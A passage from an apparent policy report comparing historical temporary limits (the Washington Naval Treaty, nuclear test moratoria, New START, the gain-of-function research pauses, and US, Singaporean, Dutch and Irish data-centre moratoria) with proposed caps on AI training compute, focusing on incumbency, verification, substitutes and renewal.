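All these limits spared existing operators, so free allocation cannot by itself explain the differences. Free allocation matters more when operators can sell or rent out the privilege. LaGuardia slots have a market price, and New York drivers pay to use someone else's licensed car. Home-health permits were harder to trade, because an agency sold within three years of enrolling usually had to enrol again as a new business, which the moratorium prevented. Owners of older agencies could still sell.

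Incumbents also value a limit less if it stops them from growing. The 2013 home-health moratorium covered new branches, so it restricted existing agencies too, whereas an airline at LaGuardia can expand by acquiring a competitor's slots.

These cases give little support for the idea that an independent reviewer makes the biggest difference. CMS reviewed its own moratorium and let it lapse, even though Congress had barred courts from examining the decision to impose one. In the hospital case, Congress had asked an independent advisory commission to study the issue, and a permanent restriction still followed. In 2019, it helped that CMS believed it had another way to control fraud and that incumbents had no reason to fight that alternative. At LaGuardia, incumbents would have lost valuable slots under the proposed replacement.

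These cases show that a regulator can have good reasons to keep a limit on the total but much weaker reasons to leave the permits with their first holders. Six cases chosen partly for their histories can't establish how often a cap entrenches incumbents.

### Permits and incumbents under an AI cap

A flat cap on training compute would not create permits of this kind, because if nobody may train a model above 10²⁴ FLOP, no company has an allowance to sell. Grandfathered models are the exception, because their owners could keep selling access to them. Better algorithms would normally let newcomers catch up without breaking the cap, but the research restrictions in the draft by Scher and colleagues could prolong the owners' advantage.

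A limit on data centres is closer to the LaGuardia order. The right to run a large site would belong to whoever had already built one, and that owner could rent out the computing power or sell the company. Regulators can also choose who gets new capacity, as Singapore has done with data centres. Licences for advanced AI, like the charters in the bill by Sanders and Casar, would favour incumbents most if companies could transfer them and new applicants faced stricter tests than existing holders.

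The largest AI developers might still oppose all of these limits. They compete by building better models, and a cap would stop them from doing so, just as the freeze in New York threatened Uber's growth. Investors who have paid for future growth would object for the same reason, and a company that expects to outcompete the others stands to lose the most.

But a cap could also raise profits by limiting an expensive contest. Suppose two developers each earn $20 billion a year in revenue and spend $12 billion on training, mostly to keep up with each other, leaving each with a profit of $8 billion. If a cap cuts their training costs to $4 billion and slower progress cuts their revenue to $15 billion, each makes a profit of $11 billion. Neither would cut back alone, because the other would take its customers, but both would gain from a rule that made them cut back together. Whether real developers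 would gain depends on how much revenue they lost and whether foreign competitors had to obey the same cap.

Opposition from the leading companies would not necessarily end the cap either. Uber and Lyft fought New York's freeze and lost, because drivers, unions and the city had their own reasons to keep it. Workers worried about their jobs or owners of existing data centres could likewise help keep an AI cap in place.

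Developers that failed to stop a cap could do what the home-health agencies did and ask for different terms at the first renewal. They might propose letting companies with a good safety record train larger models while newcomers stay under the limit. That could be sound policy, because an experienced developer may have better security and controls. It would also give the leading companies a reason to defend a cap they had opposed.

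## Time-limited arms and research restraints between rivals

The record suggests that rival governments sometimes keep arms limits even when one side sees a chance to gain a lead. Each limit described here lasted at least as long as its first term, and disputes over status and territory did as much to end some of them as the prospect of a technical lead.

### Battleships between the wars

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships that they could barely afford. British output fell by 9.7 percent in 1921. In *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, Maurer and Maurer (2023) attribute the agreement that followed to pressure at home to cut spending and to fear of American industry. The head of the Japanese navy thought competing with the United States was hopeless. President Warren Harding planned to use that fear, and told a journalist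 privately that "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it".

Five naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922, and it took effect on 17 August 1923. Its text, published in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The three largest navies scrapped or cancelled 66 capital ships.

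The treaty also imposed what the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) calls a ten-year building holiday. There were exceptions: Britain could build two new battleships, and France and Italy could start replacements in 1927. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the holiday to the end of 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

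Navies put the money they saved into ships with looser limits. A cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, but navies could build any number of them, so cancelling one 40,000-ton battleship freed enough tonnage for four cruisers. The treaty set limits on aircraft carriers above what existing fleets required, and let each power convert into carriers two ships it would otherwise have scrapped. Japan used that clause to build two of the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, where the main targets were battleships, which the treaty had restricted. The 1930 treaty closed part of the gap by capping the three largest navies' total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

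The treaty had no inspections. Japan built some ships slightly over the limits and kept the excess secret, according to 19FortyFive. But nobody could hide a whole battleship programme, and the cheating was small compared with what the treaty prevented.

Under Article XXIII (copy at the National Library of New Zealand), the Washington Naval Treaty would run until 31 December 1936 and then continue unless one of its five members had given two years' notice, which would end it for all of them. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. The treaty's limits had been in force for just over 13 years when it ended on 31 December 1936. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) incorrectly gives 24 years in a survey of treaty exit clauses.

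Japan's main complaint was about rank. Its ambassador, Saito, wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted "the discontinuance of the ratio system", which held its battleship fleet to 60 percent of the American one. Secretary of State Cordell Hull regretted the decision but accepted in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934) that any nation had the right not to renew.

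Competition mattered too, because Japan's naval leaders had changed their minds about American resolve. In the 1920s they had expected the United States to win any naval race. By the mid-1930s they thought it was too absorbed in the Depression to enter one. President Franklin Roosevelt at first seemed to prove them right by holding back American building, hoping to draw Japan into a new agreement. Japan walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936 and in November 1937 began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

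Britain, France and the United States signed a successor treaty in 1936 that let them raise the limits if a country outside the treaty exceeded them, and they raised them in 1938. Japan had gained a head start of a few years by leaving the treaty system first, but American building then grew to a scale that Japan could not match. Maurer and Maurer argue that Japan attacked in 1941 partly to use its lead before it disappeared.

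### The nuclear test moratorium that collapsed

In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear tests for one year if the Soviet Union also stopped. The year would start on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin. Britain made the same offer. The Soviet Union tested twice in the first days of November and then stopped. The three governments relied on parallel promises that any of them could withdraw, with no treaty or agreed inspections.

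The American promise not to test expired on 31 December 1959, after a short extension. Eisenhower announced that the United States was now free to test but would give notice first. Neither the United States, Britain nor the Soviet Union tested for another 20 months, so the informal restraint lasted longer than the period Eisenhower had originally offered.

The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded a bomb on 1 September. It had secretly prepared a long series of tests, including a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever tested. The United States responded with a small underground test two weeks later but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962. By leaving the moratorium first, the Soviet Union gained nearly eight months in which only it conducted large tests.

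The timing suggests that the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing for political as well as military reasons. East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall less than three weeks earlier, and a summit had collapsed in 1960 after Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane. France, which had never joined the moratorium, had already tested four bombs, and Moscow used this to argue that the West was still testing. But a test series that large takes months to prepare, so the Berlin crisis cannot have been the only reason.

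Talks on a permanent ban on nuclear tests stalled over inspection, because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control implies for AI, reports that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where detection was easy, but allowed them underground. Both countries then moved their testing underground and continued for almost three decades.

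### The test moratorium that has lasted

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 23 September 1992. The following month Congress banned testing for nine months. The law then allowed up to 15 tests, mainly to check safety and reliability, and banned all testing after September 1996 unless another country tested.

President Bill Clinton never used the 15 permitted tests. He extended the halt in July 1993 and again the next year, even though China had tested in between. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which lifted the American ban under the law's terms, but the United States did not resume testing. It had already signed the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The Senate rejected that treaty in 1999 and it has never entered into force, although signatories have a general duty not to defeat its purpose. Since 1998, no statute has required the American halt, which has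 depended on that duty and on presidents' choices.

Leaving first has been much less attractive than it was in 1961. The United States carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests, and its laboratories can study their weapons with computer simulations and with experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. Specialists interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) said that other nations would follow an American test and get a chance to catch up. The leader in this case benefits from a freeze as long as its rivals also observe it.

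That condition is now in doubt. The United States alleges that China carried out a very small nuclear explosion in June 2020 and that Russia has also tested in secret. In October 2025 President Trump ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that he gave the order to the Department of War, which does not test nuclear weapons, and that later statements by his officials did not make clear whether he meant explosions.

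In *The CTBT at 30*, Kimball (2026) describes the evidence about the 2020 event as inconclusive. Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the test ban. The treaty's monitoring stations are working, but short-notice inspections cannot begin until nine more states ratify, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. A very small test could therefore escape detection, and a country accused of one has no agreed way to clear itself.

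As of autumn 2026 the moratorium was holding. Kimball said in September that the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards an explosive test that year, but he believed it was still exploring the option. In October the US mission to the United Nations called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". American and Chinese officials were discussing the allegation in private. *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (Kimball, 2026) describes press reports that they had also discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites, but senior Chinese officials denied having proposed any. If the moratorium ends over this dispute, suspicion of small violations will have contributed more to its end than any known gain from testing.

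### New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect on 5 February 2011. Each side could deploy at most 1,550 nuclear warheads, by the treaty's counting rules, on at most 700 long-range missiles and bombers. The initial term was ten years, which the two sides could extend by up to five, and either side could withdraw on three months' notice. Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended the treaty by the full five years in 2021, days before the deadline. Nothing in the treaty allowed a further extension, so it expired on 5 February 2026.

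New START had far stronger verification than the earlier cases. Each side could make 18 inspections a year and the two exchanged data on their forces, but this system failed well before the limits did. The Covid-19 pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, Russia refused to restart them in 2022, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation during the war in Ukraine. Russia said it would still respect the limits. The US State Department reported in January 2025 that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but the department could not be sure without inspections.

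Neither government used its right to withdraw, and no large build-up is known to have taken place in the treaty's last years. The repeated-game model predicts less restraint than this in a final period that both sides can foresee. One reason for the difference may be that new missiles and submarines take years to build. Loading stored warheads onto existing missiles is quicker, taking months or years depending on the weapon.

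In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Washington wanted a better agreement that would include China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). China's arsenal is much smaller but growing quickly, and the treaty did not restrict it. An American planner could therefore see the treaty as limiting the United States while China caught up.

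When New START expired, there were reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein (2026), *(Just Like) New START is Over*). If the deal existed, it did not produce a new treaty. Kommersant's source said in August that the two countries were not discussing one, and in late September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp (2026), *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed the failure to extend New START on an American wish to keep the ability to add warheads quickly, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026), *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear*.

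On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two first make deep cuts, which may leave some room for negotiation.

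It is unclear whether an informal limit has replaced the written one. Neither side has announced exceeding the old limits, but they no longer exchange the data that would show whether they had. Each government now has to estimate how many warheads the other's missiles carry, and cautious planners will assume a high number.

### Risky virus research

Laboratories in other countries could have moved ahead during the American pause on certain virus experiments, though the pause did not involve a treaty. The dispute over these experiments began in 2011, when two groups showed that they could make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but they ended up stopping for about a year.

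On 17 October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause had no end date and was to last until the government had reviewed the risks and adopted a new policy.

Federal officials halted 21 projects and later let ten go ahead. They enforced the pause by reading grant proposals, so it applied only to researchers who depended on federal money. A private company or foreign government could fund the same experiment. Officials also had to predict what an experiment would do to a virus. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) decided that the pause did not cover a grant that supported coronavirus research in Wuhan, and critics later attacked that decision.

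The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing risky proposals before funding them. An advisory board had spent more than a year on the question. The government lifted the pause because it had finished its rules, not because a foreign laboratory had pulled ahead. The new system was narrow, and by 2023 the department had reviewed only a handful of projects under it.

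The Covid-19 pandemic reopened the issue. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and told the White House science office to replace the policy within 120 days. The order also barred funding for such work in China and other countries he considered unsafe. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, and the science office missed its deadline. As with the first pause, the end of the second depends on officials finishing a policy, so delay keeps the pause in force.

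### Why each limit ended

| Measure | Planned first term | Actual length | Who wanted to keep or end it | Practical effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | To the end of 1936, then until two years after notice | Just over 13 years | Britain and the United States kept it; Japan ended it | 66 capital ships scrapped or cancelled | Expiry |
| Test moratorium of 1958 | One year | Two years and ten months | The Soviet Union ended it | Almost no tests by the three powers | Outlived its written term, then collapsed |
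| US test moratorium of 1992 | Nine months | 34 years so far | Presidents kept it; some US officials now attack the test ban | No US nuclear explosions | Deliberate renewal, then informal restraint |
| New START | Ten years | 15 years | Russia offered to keep the numbers; the United States wanted China included | 1,550 deployed warheads each | Renewed once, then expiry |
| US virus research pause of 2014 | Until a new policy | Three years and two months | Officials ended it; Trump began another in 2025 | 21 projects halted, ten later exempted | Deliberate renewal, with the pause replaced by reviews |

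Competition best explains why the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961. It sought a specific gain, prepared in secret and achieved it. Even so, the moratorium had lasted through 20 months in which no promise barred testing, and US-Soviet relations had badly worsened by the time it ended.

In the naval case, competition and political breakdown are difficult to separate. Japan wanted a larger fleet because its leaders had rejected the settlement in Asia that the ratio was part of. They had already seized Manchuria in 1931. Better inspections would not have saved the treaty, since Japan left openly and legally. A higher ratio might have kept Japan in for longer, but it would have allowed the fleet that the other powers feared.

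The end of New START looks more like political breakdown. The war in Ukraine ended the inspections and the routine contact between officials. Competition also played a part, because China's growth made an equal limit between the United States and Russia less attractive to Washington. Only the virus pause ended because it had served its purpose, and it was also the only one of the five that a single government could complete on its own.

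Informal restraint on nuclear testing lasted for 20 months after 1959 and for 28 years after 1998, probably because countries had less to gain from being the first to test in the later period. In 1961 both sides still had a lot to learn from large explosions, whereas by 1998 the main nuclear powers had working designs and other ways to maintain them. Two examples are too few to establish this, and the later period also had a signed treaty and better monitoring.

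### What carries over to AI

The United States and China lead in AI, a similarly small group to the three countries that mattered most in 1922 and the two in 2011. A small group makes bargaining easier, but a country outside the deal can weaken it, as France did in 1960 and China has more recently. An AI cap agreed by two governments would face the same strain if a third country approached the frontier.

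The naval treaty fixed a ranking, and the country ranked below the top resented it. A flat cap on training compute would set the same limit for both sides, as New START did, so it would restrict whoever was ahead more. If the cap ended, the country with more unused chips could expand faster, much as a country with stored warheads can load them onto its missiles. Its rival would know that it had the most to gain from leaving first.

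The most consistent pattern in these cases is that states shifted to substitutes the limit didn't cover. Navies built cruisers and carriers, and nuclear powers tested underground. Under a cap on training compute, developers would look for better algorithms and data, or run existing models for longer on each problem. Daley notes that running models for longer can add capabilities without a new training run. Governments can extend a limit to the substitutes, as they did in the 1930 naval treaty, but that took eight years, and by then the cruisers were in service.

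AI developers would not wait eight years. A battleship took about three years to build, so two years' notice gave other navies time to respond. In AI, two years would span several generations of models. A government that discovered a secret training run after it had finished would be too late. Daley writes that detection at that stage "provides information, not a warning". The critics surveyed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) similarly argue that AI may develop faster than international institutions can respond.

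Governments also owned the warships and the warheads, whereas private companies own most of the AI chips and models. An international agreement would not bind those companies until each country passed laws to enforce it. The US government enforced the virus research pause through grants, so it could not have stopped a laboratory with its own money. A pause enforced the same way would not stop the largest AI developers, because they do not depend on government grants.

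Counting would also be harder for AI. The Washington treaty named all 70 capital ships that the five powers could initially keep, and observers could see those ships in harbour. AI chips number in the millions, and a developer could split a training run among several sites. A cluster may also serve commercial customers and military programmes, so an inspector checking for forbidden training could learn a great deal about both.

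Daley argues that this could set off a cycle. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, opponents at home use the remaining uncertainty to demand stricter checks, and stricter checks increase the fear of spying. The test-ban talks of 1963 failed in roughly this way. He suggests that the United States and China might begin with a weaker bargain, declaring large training runs to each other without forbidding them. Even that would appeal only if neither side expected a small lead to become permanent, since a country that expected this would lose by warning its rival.

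Large clusters are easier to detect because they need a lot of power and specialised chips, and satellites can see the buildings. Scientists spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments wrote those methods into the 1996 test ban, which suggests that technical work can start before a political agreement. AMC Insights (2026) found that the most durable verification systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from hidden cheating and no other way to discover it. Governments that believed a secret training run could be decisive would meet the first condition, but the same belief would make them more tempted to start one.

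## Pauses in building data centres

Data-centre pauses are the largest body of direct evidence about temporary limits on computing power, although most officials who adopted them were not trying to make AI safer. A typical pause stops a city or county from approving new data centres while its planners decide where the centres may go and how much noise and water use to allow. Existing centres usually keep running, so a pause slows the growth of computing power but doesn't restrict the use of chips already installed.

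### The American count

*Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) counted 222 moratoria on data centres and energy projects in 30 US states by April 2026, some of them still proposals. About 207 of them covered data centres. Ohio, Michigan and Georgia had the most. Of the 213 with a known date, 59 came in 2025 and 130 in the first four months of 2026. The newsletter Interconnected counts only moratoria in force, and its total rose from 55 in April to 183 by August.

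Most of these pauses are short. Among 154 texts that give a term in numbers, the median was 365 days. That figure reflects the law as well as planners' needs, because some states cap the length of a moratorium, and the US Supreme Court suggested in 2002 that one lasting more than a year deserves special scepticism. (In the same case it upheld a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe.)

Of the 348 texts that Bommarito analysed, only 13.5 percent end the pause automatically if permanent rules are in place before the fixed date. The city of Mason, Michigan, used such a clause and lifted its 90-day pause in under five weeks, after creating a new zoning district for technology. Without the clause, a pause can continue after the permanent rules are in place, until it expires or is repealed.

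Bommarito also found 17 extensions among 98 moratoria. That does not mean a local pause has a 17 percent chance of renewal, because most of the 98 had not yet reached their end date. A one-year pause adopted in February 2026 could not have come up for renewal by April. A renewal rate should count only the pauses that somebody has had to decide about:

renewal rate = extended ÷ (extended + replaced by rules + repealed + lapsed).

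The rate would be 50 percent if 34 of the 98 had reached that point, and 25 percent if 68 had. Even the corrected rate would probably be misleading, because the pauses with the shortest terms end first. A county that gives itself 90 days to write rules on an unfamiliar industry is more likely to need an extension than one that gives itself a year.

The texts are often loosely drafted. About 59 percent do not define a data centre, so a developer could argue that its "server farm" is something else. If a pause applies only above 5,000 square feet, a developer could avoid it by building 4,999 square feet. Bommarito offers these examples as warnings to drafters, not as recorded cases of evasion.

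### Rules, lapse or another extension

Georgia's pauses began in March 2025, and several have ended. Coweta County adopted a 180-day pause while it faced a proposal for a campus of about 830 acres, reported to cost $17 billion. In December 2025 the county replaced the pause with a permanent ordinance. The city of Social Circle adopted a 90-day pause in September 2025, extended it once, and in January 2026 began requiring special permits for data centres. Both governments wrote rules during the pause and then lifted it, as supporters of moratoria recommend.

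Douglas and Troup counties also adopted 90-day pauses in 2025. Bommarito found no replacement rules in either county, and both pauses appear to have lapsed. Troup adopted its pause in response to a proposed $9.7 billion campus that would draw nearly 600 megawatts, about as much as several hundred thousand homes. If its pause did lapse, the county went back to the zoning code that officials had thought inadequate a few months earlier.

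DeKalb County, in the Atlanta suburbs, has taken much longer. It adopted a 100-day pause in July 2025, after a developer proposed a million-square-foot campus, and extended it in October and December. The AJC (2025), Atlanta's main newspaper, reported that some residents at the December meeting criticised commissioners for considering regulation instead of a ban. WABE's *DeKalb County Commission extends data center moratorium* (2026) reports that commissioners extended the pause again on 9 June 2026, to 30 September.

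By then DeKalb County's planners had written four drafts of permanent rules. According to the county's *Data Center Text Amendment*, the rules would have confined large centres to industrial land, required a special permit for all but the smaller centres, and limited a campus to a million square feet. On the morning of 23 June commissioners postponed their decision until August, but that afternoon they unanimously rejected the rules. *DeKalb Commission votes against amendment that would regulate data centers* (Williams, 2026) reports that at least a dozen residents had spoken against the draft and nobody had spoken for it.

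Three commissioners had argued earlier in the day that the county needed the rules even to keep data centres out, because its code did not mention them. LaDena Bolton, one of the three, said, "In order to say no to a data center ..." The county has since extended the pause to 2027, according to WABE's *DeKalb extends data center moratorium to 2027 amid regulatory debate*. The pause was planned to last 100 days and has lasted about 17 months so far.

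In September 2026, commissioners in Bulloch County, south-east Georgia, voted 4 to 3 against a permanent ban on data centres, with the chairman breaking the tie (Statesboro Herald, *County commission, by 4-3 vote with chair’s tiebreaker, kills proposal*, 2026). The county's temporary pause stayed in force, and on 1 December the commissioners present extended it by six months without dissent (Statesboro Herald, *Bulloch commissioners extend data center moratorium another 6 months*, 2026).

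Oh's bargaining model helps to explain both results. If a pause ends with nothing in its place, developers can apply under an older code that was not written with data centres in mind, and few commissioners want that. Commissioners who favour a ban and those who favour strict rules disagree about the permanent policy, but both prefer another six months of the pause to no policy, so an extension is the only motion they can both support.

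Georgia law makes the extension even easier. The state's supreme court held in 2001 that a "truly temporary moratorium" is not a final zoning decision, so a county can adopt one without the notices and hearings that permanent rules require. Jones County had to withdraw its new data-centre rules in November 2025 because of mistakes in the notices. But a county that keeps renewing a pause will find it harder to persuade a judge that the pause is truly temporary.

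Local pauses also differ politically from a national compute cap, whose benefits are widely spread. Neighbours of a proposed data centre expect to live with the noise and the power lines, and they vote for the county commissioners. The developer usually has no vote there and can look for land in the next county. Local pauses therefore have organised defenders who are not incumbent firms, so they are more likely to be renewed than a cap on training.

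DeKalb's pause is not yet a clear case of entrenchment, because its original reason, the lack of rules, still holds. But it holds only because commissioners voted the rules down. The case also shows a weakness in clauses that end a pause when permanent rules are adopted. They stop a pause from outlasting its purpose, but they give anyone who prefers the pause a reason to defeat the rules.

Extensions have become common elsewhere. Cobb County, next to Atlanta, extended its moratorium by 180 days in August 2026 (WSB-TV, *Cobb County commission extends data center moratorium 180 days*, 2026). In November, Marietta, a city in the same county, extended its pause to the end of 2027 (WSB-TV, *Metro Atlanta city extends data center moratorium through end of 2027*, 2026). San Francisco, Charlotte and Baltimore County also extended pauses in 2026.

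Woodford County adopted a permanent ban on data centres, and by April 2026 officials in St. Charles, Missouri, were moving towards one after a moratorium that began in August 2025, according to ForkLog (2026). Athens-Clarke County in Georgia adopted rules for data centres in April 2026 and immediately asked its planners to draft more, including limits on their size and clustering, according to Grady Newsource's *Athens Mayor, Commissioners To Decide Future Of Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

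A pause can also end the dispute that caused it. Howell Township in Michigan adopted a six-month moratorium when a developer proposed a $1 billion campus backed by Meta, and the developer later withdrew its request to rezone the land. The pause may not have caused the withdrawal, since residents would have opposed the project anyway.

### Statewide pauses and the federal bill

A company blocked by a pause in one county can apply in the next. Bommarito thinks this helps pauses spread, because the neighbouring county faces the same proposals and the same anger from residents. A statewide pause removes most of these alternatives, but it needs the consent of politicians who want the investment.

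In spring 2026, Maine's legislature passed a bill to pause construction of new data centres above 20 megawatts statewide until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. Exempting every town with a closed mill, however, would have left little of the pause.

New York imposed a one-year pause by state order in July 2026, so its first renewal decision will come in mid-2027. The state had adopted a similar limit in 2022, a two-year moratorium on new cryptocurrency mines that burn fossil fuel for their electricity.

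On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to connect to the state's main electricity network. The network's operator, ERCOT, said it would need at most nine months for the audit. Universal Asset Owners' *Texas Just Discovered It Has a Veto Over the AI Build* (2026), written for large investors, gave a 35 percent chance that connections would remain blocked after April 2027. In that case, delay by officials would prolong the limit, as it did with the pauses on virus research.

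Other states deny local governments the power to impose pauses. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that forbids cities to adopt data-centre moratoria, and courts in Virginia have held that counties have no power to adopt them. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, instead ended developers' automatic right to build them in its main industrial districts in March 2025, but exempted applications it had accepted before February.

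Congress has not passed the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, whose nationwide halt would last until a later law expressly ended it. Local experience suggests this condition would be hard to meet, since even DeKalb's commissioners had not adopted permanent rules after a year of work.

### How much construction the pauses have stopped

Estimates of the effect differ widely, mainly because they count different things. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, tracks local opposition. It estimated that opponents blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. Its figure for the following three months was $98 billion.

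SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of chip and data-centre supply, reviews every construction site in its database dozens of times a year. In June 2026 it dismissed reports that developers had delayed or cancelled half of that year's American data centres. It said that over the previous six months its forecast of the capacity that the largest cloud companies would have built by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent, and its forecast for centres that rent out space had changed by less than 5 percent.

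In October the firm checked the moratoria project by project and found about 21 gigawatts of planned data centres in areas with a moratorium. It expected delays at only three projects, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts. The other pauses did not cover the project's site, did not affect its permits or did not affect its timeline, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. A county's pause does not apply to land inside a city, for example, and a pause on new applications does not stop a developer that already has its permits.

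The delayed projects make up 11 percent of the capacity in moratorium areas. If all three were due in 2027, they would be about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts the firm expects to come online in the United States that year. The audit excluded a pause by the Texas environmental regulator.

An example helps explain the gap between the two estimates. If a lawsuit delays the first building of a ten-year, $10 billion campus by three months, a count of projects that met opposition can record the full $10 billion as delayed. A forecast of next year's capacity may not change, because the company can make up the three months or was waiting for a transformer anyway. Data Center Watch also counts projects that opponents stopped without a moratorium, by persuading officials to refuse a permit.

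The site audit is the better evidence of how much computing power the pauses have held back so far, but it probably understates the longer-term effect. Large data centres take years to plan and build, so most of those due in 2027 had their land and permits before the wave of pauses began. A pause on applications in 2026 affects centres that would have opened in 2028 or later, and some of these may never appear in a forecast because the developer gave up before applying. Many of the affected centres will open elsewhere, which reduces the national effect but not the local one.

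Both organisations also have a commercial interest in their findings. Investors pay SemiAnalysis for forecasts that differ from the headlines, and the other company, which monitors threats, benefits when clients worry about opposition.

A third count falls between them. The research firm Sightline had recorded nine cancelled projects by February 2026, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Sightline also found that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late. That figure covers delays of every kind, including shortages of electrical equipment, so it does not measure the effect of moratoria.

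Even the delayed capacity is large compared with the training limits in AI safety proposals. If each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 2.3 gigawatts could run 1.6 million of them. Working together at 40 percent of their top speed, they would take a little over four hours to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Sanders and Casar pause would apply. The centres already running could therefore train many models above such a level during a complete construction halt. A building pause limits how many large runs the industry can carry out, and how many customers it can serve, a few years later.

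Some permanent rules that follow a pause may reduce construction more than the pause did. AEP Ohio, an electricity company, stopped accepting requests for power from large new data centres in 2023. It lifted the halt in 2025 under terms that required these customers to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they had reserved, even if they used less. Its list of requests then shrank from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the withdrawn requests were probably speculative, because a developer could previously ask several utilities for power at little cost and build only once.

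### Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin

In 2019 Singapore's government stopped making land available for new data centres, with no published end date. The island has little land and few sources of renewable energy, and by 2020 data centres were using about 7 percent of its electricity. In January 2022 ministers announced that they would allow new centres again, but only selected ones.

Singapore was slow to resume allocating capacity. The government invited proposals in July 2022 and announced the results a year later, almost four years after the pause began. It received more than 20 proposals and allocated a total of about 80 megawatts to four winners: Equinix, Microsoft, the Chinese operator GDS, and a partnership of AirTrunk and ByteDance. In 2024 the government promised at least 300 megawatts more, and in 2026 it allocated 200 megawatts to four operators. Together, the two rounds added a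 fifth to the roughly 1,400 megawatts Singapore already had.

Demand moved from Singapore to Johor, the Malaysian state across a short causeway. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021. By 2024 it had more than 1,000 megawatts running, under construction or planned. Cheap land and power would have attracted some of this without the pause, but many customers wanted to be near Singapore and could not get space there. Johor's officials have since begun rejecting applications because of the strain on water and electricity.

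Singapore's pause is the clearest example of a local limit moving computing power instead of reducing it. It succeeded for Singapore because the electricity demand moved too, but a limit meant to slow AI development would fail if it had the same effect, since a model trained in Johor is as capable as one trained in Singapore.

Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centres in July 2019. A year later they allowed growth again in designated areas, up to a set amount of power. In 2025 Amsterdam went back to refusing new centres, this time until at least 2030, because the grid was full. The Dutch government also imposed a nine-month national pause on the very largest centres in 2022, followed by permanent rules that confined them to two areas.

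In Dublin, the grid operator EirGrid in effect stopped offering connections to new data centres from early 2022, and expected to continue until 2028. Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 22 percent in 2024. Some developers tried to get round the limit by asking for gas connections to generate their own power. The halt ended early because officials found a condition that dealt with the original problem. In December 2025 the energy regulator replaced the halt with a rule that new centres must provide enough generation or storage to match their demand.

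| Measure | Planned first term | Actual length | Who wanted to keep or end it | Practical effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coweta County | 180 days | Ended December 2025 | Residents opposed a large campus; commissioners wrote rules | No new approvals | Deliberate renewal, with the pause replaced by rules |
| Social Circle | 90 days | About four months | City officials extended it once, then ended it | No new approvals, with an approved project exempt | Deliberate renewal, with the pause replaced by permits |
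| Douglas and Troup counties | 90 days | Apparently 90 days | Nobody is known to have sought an extension | A short delay | Apparent expiry |
| DeKalb County | 100 days | About 17 months so far | Residents opposed the rules that would have replaced it | No new or expanded centres | Repeated extension |
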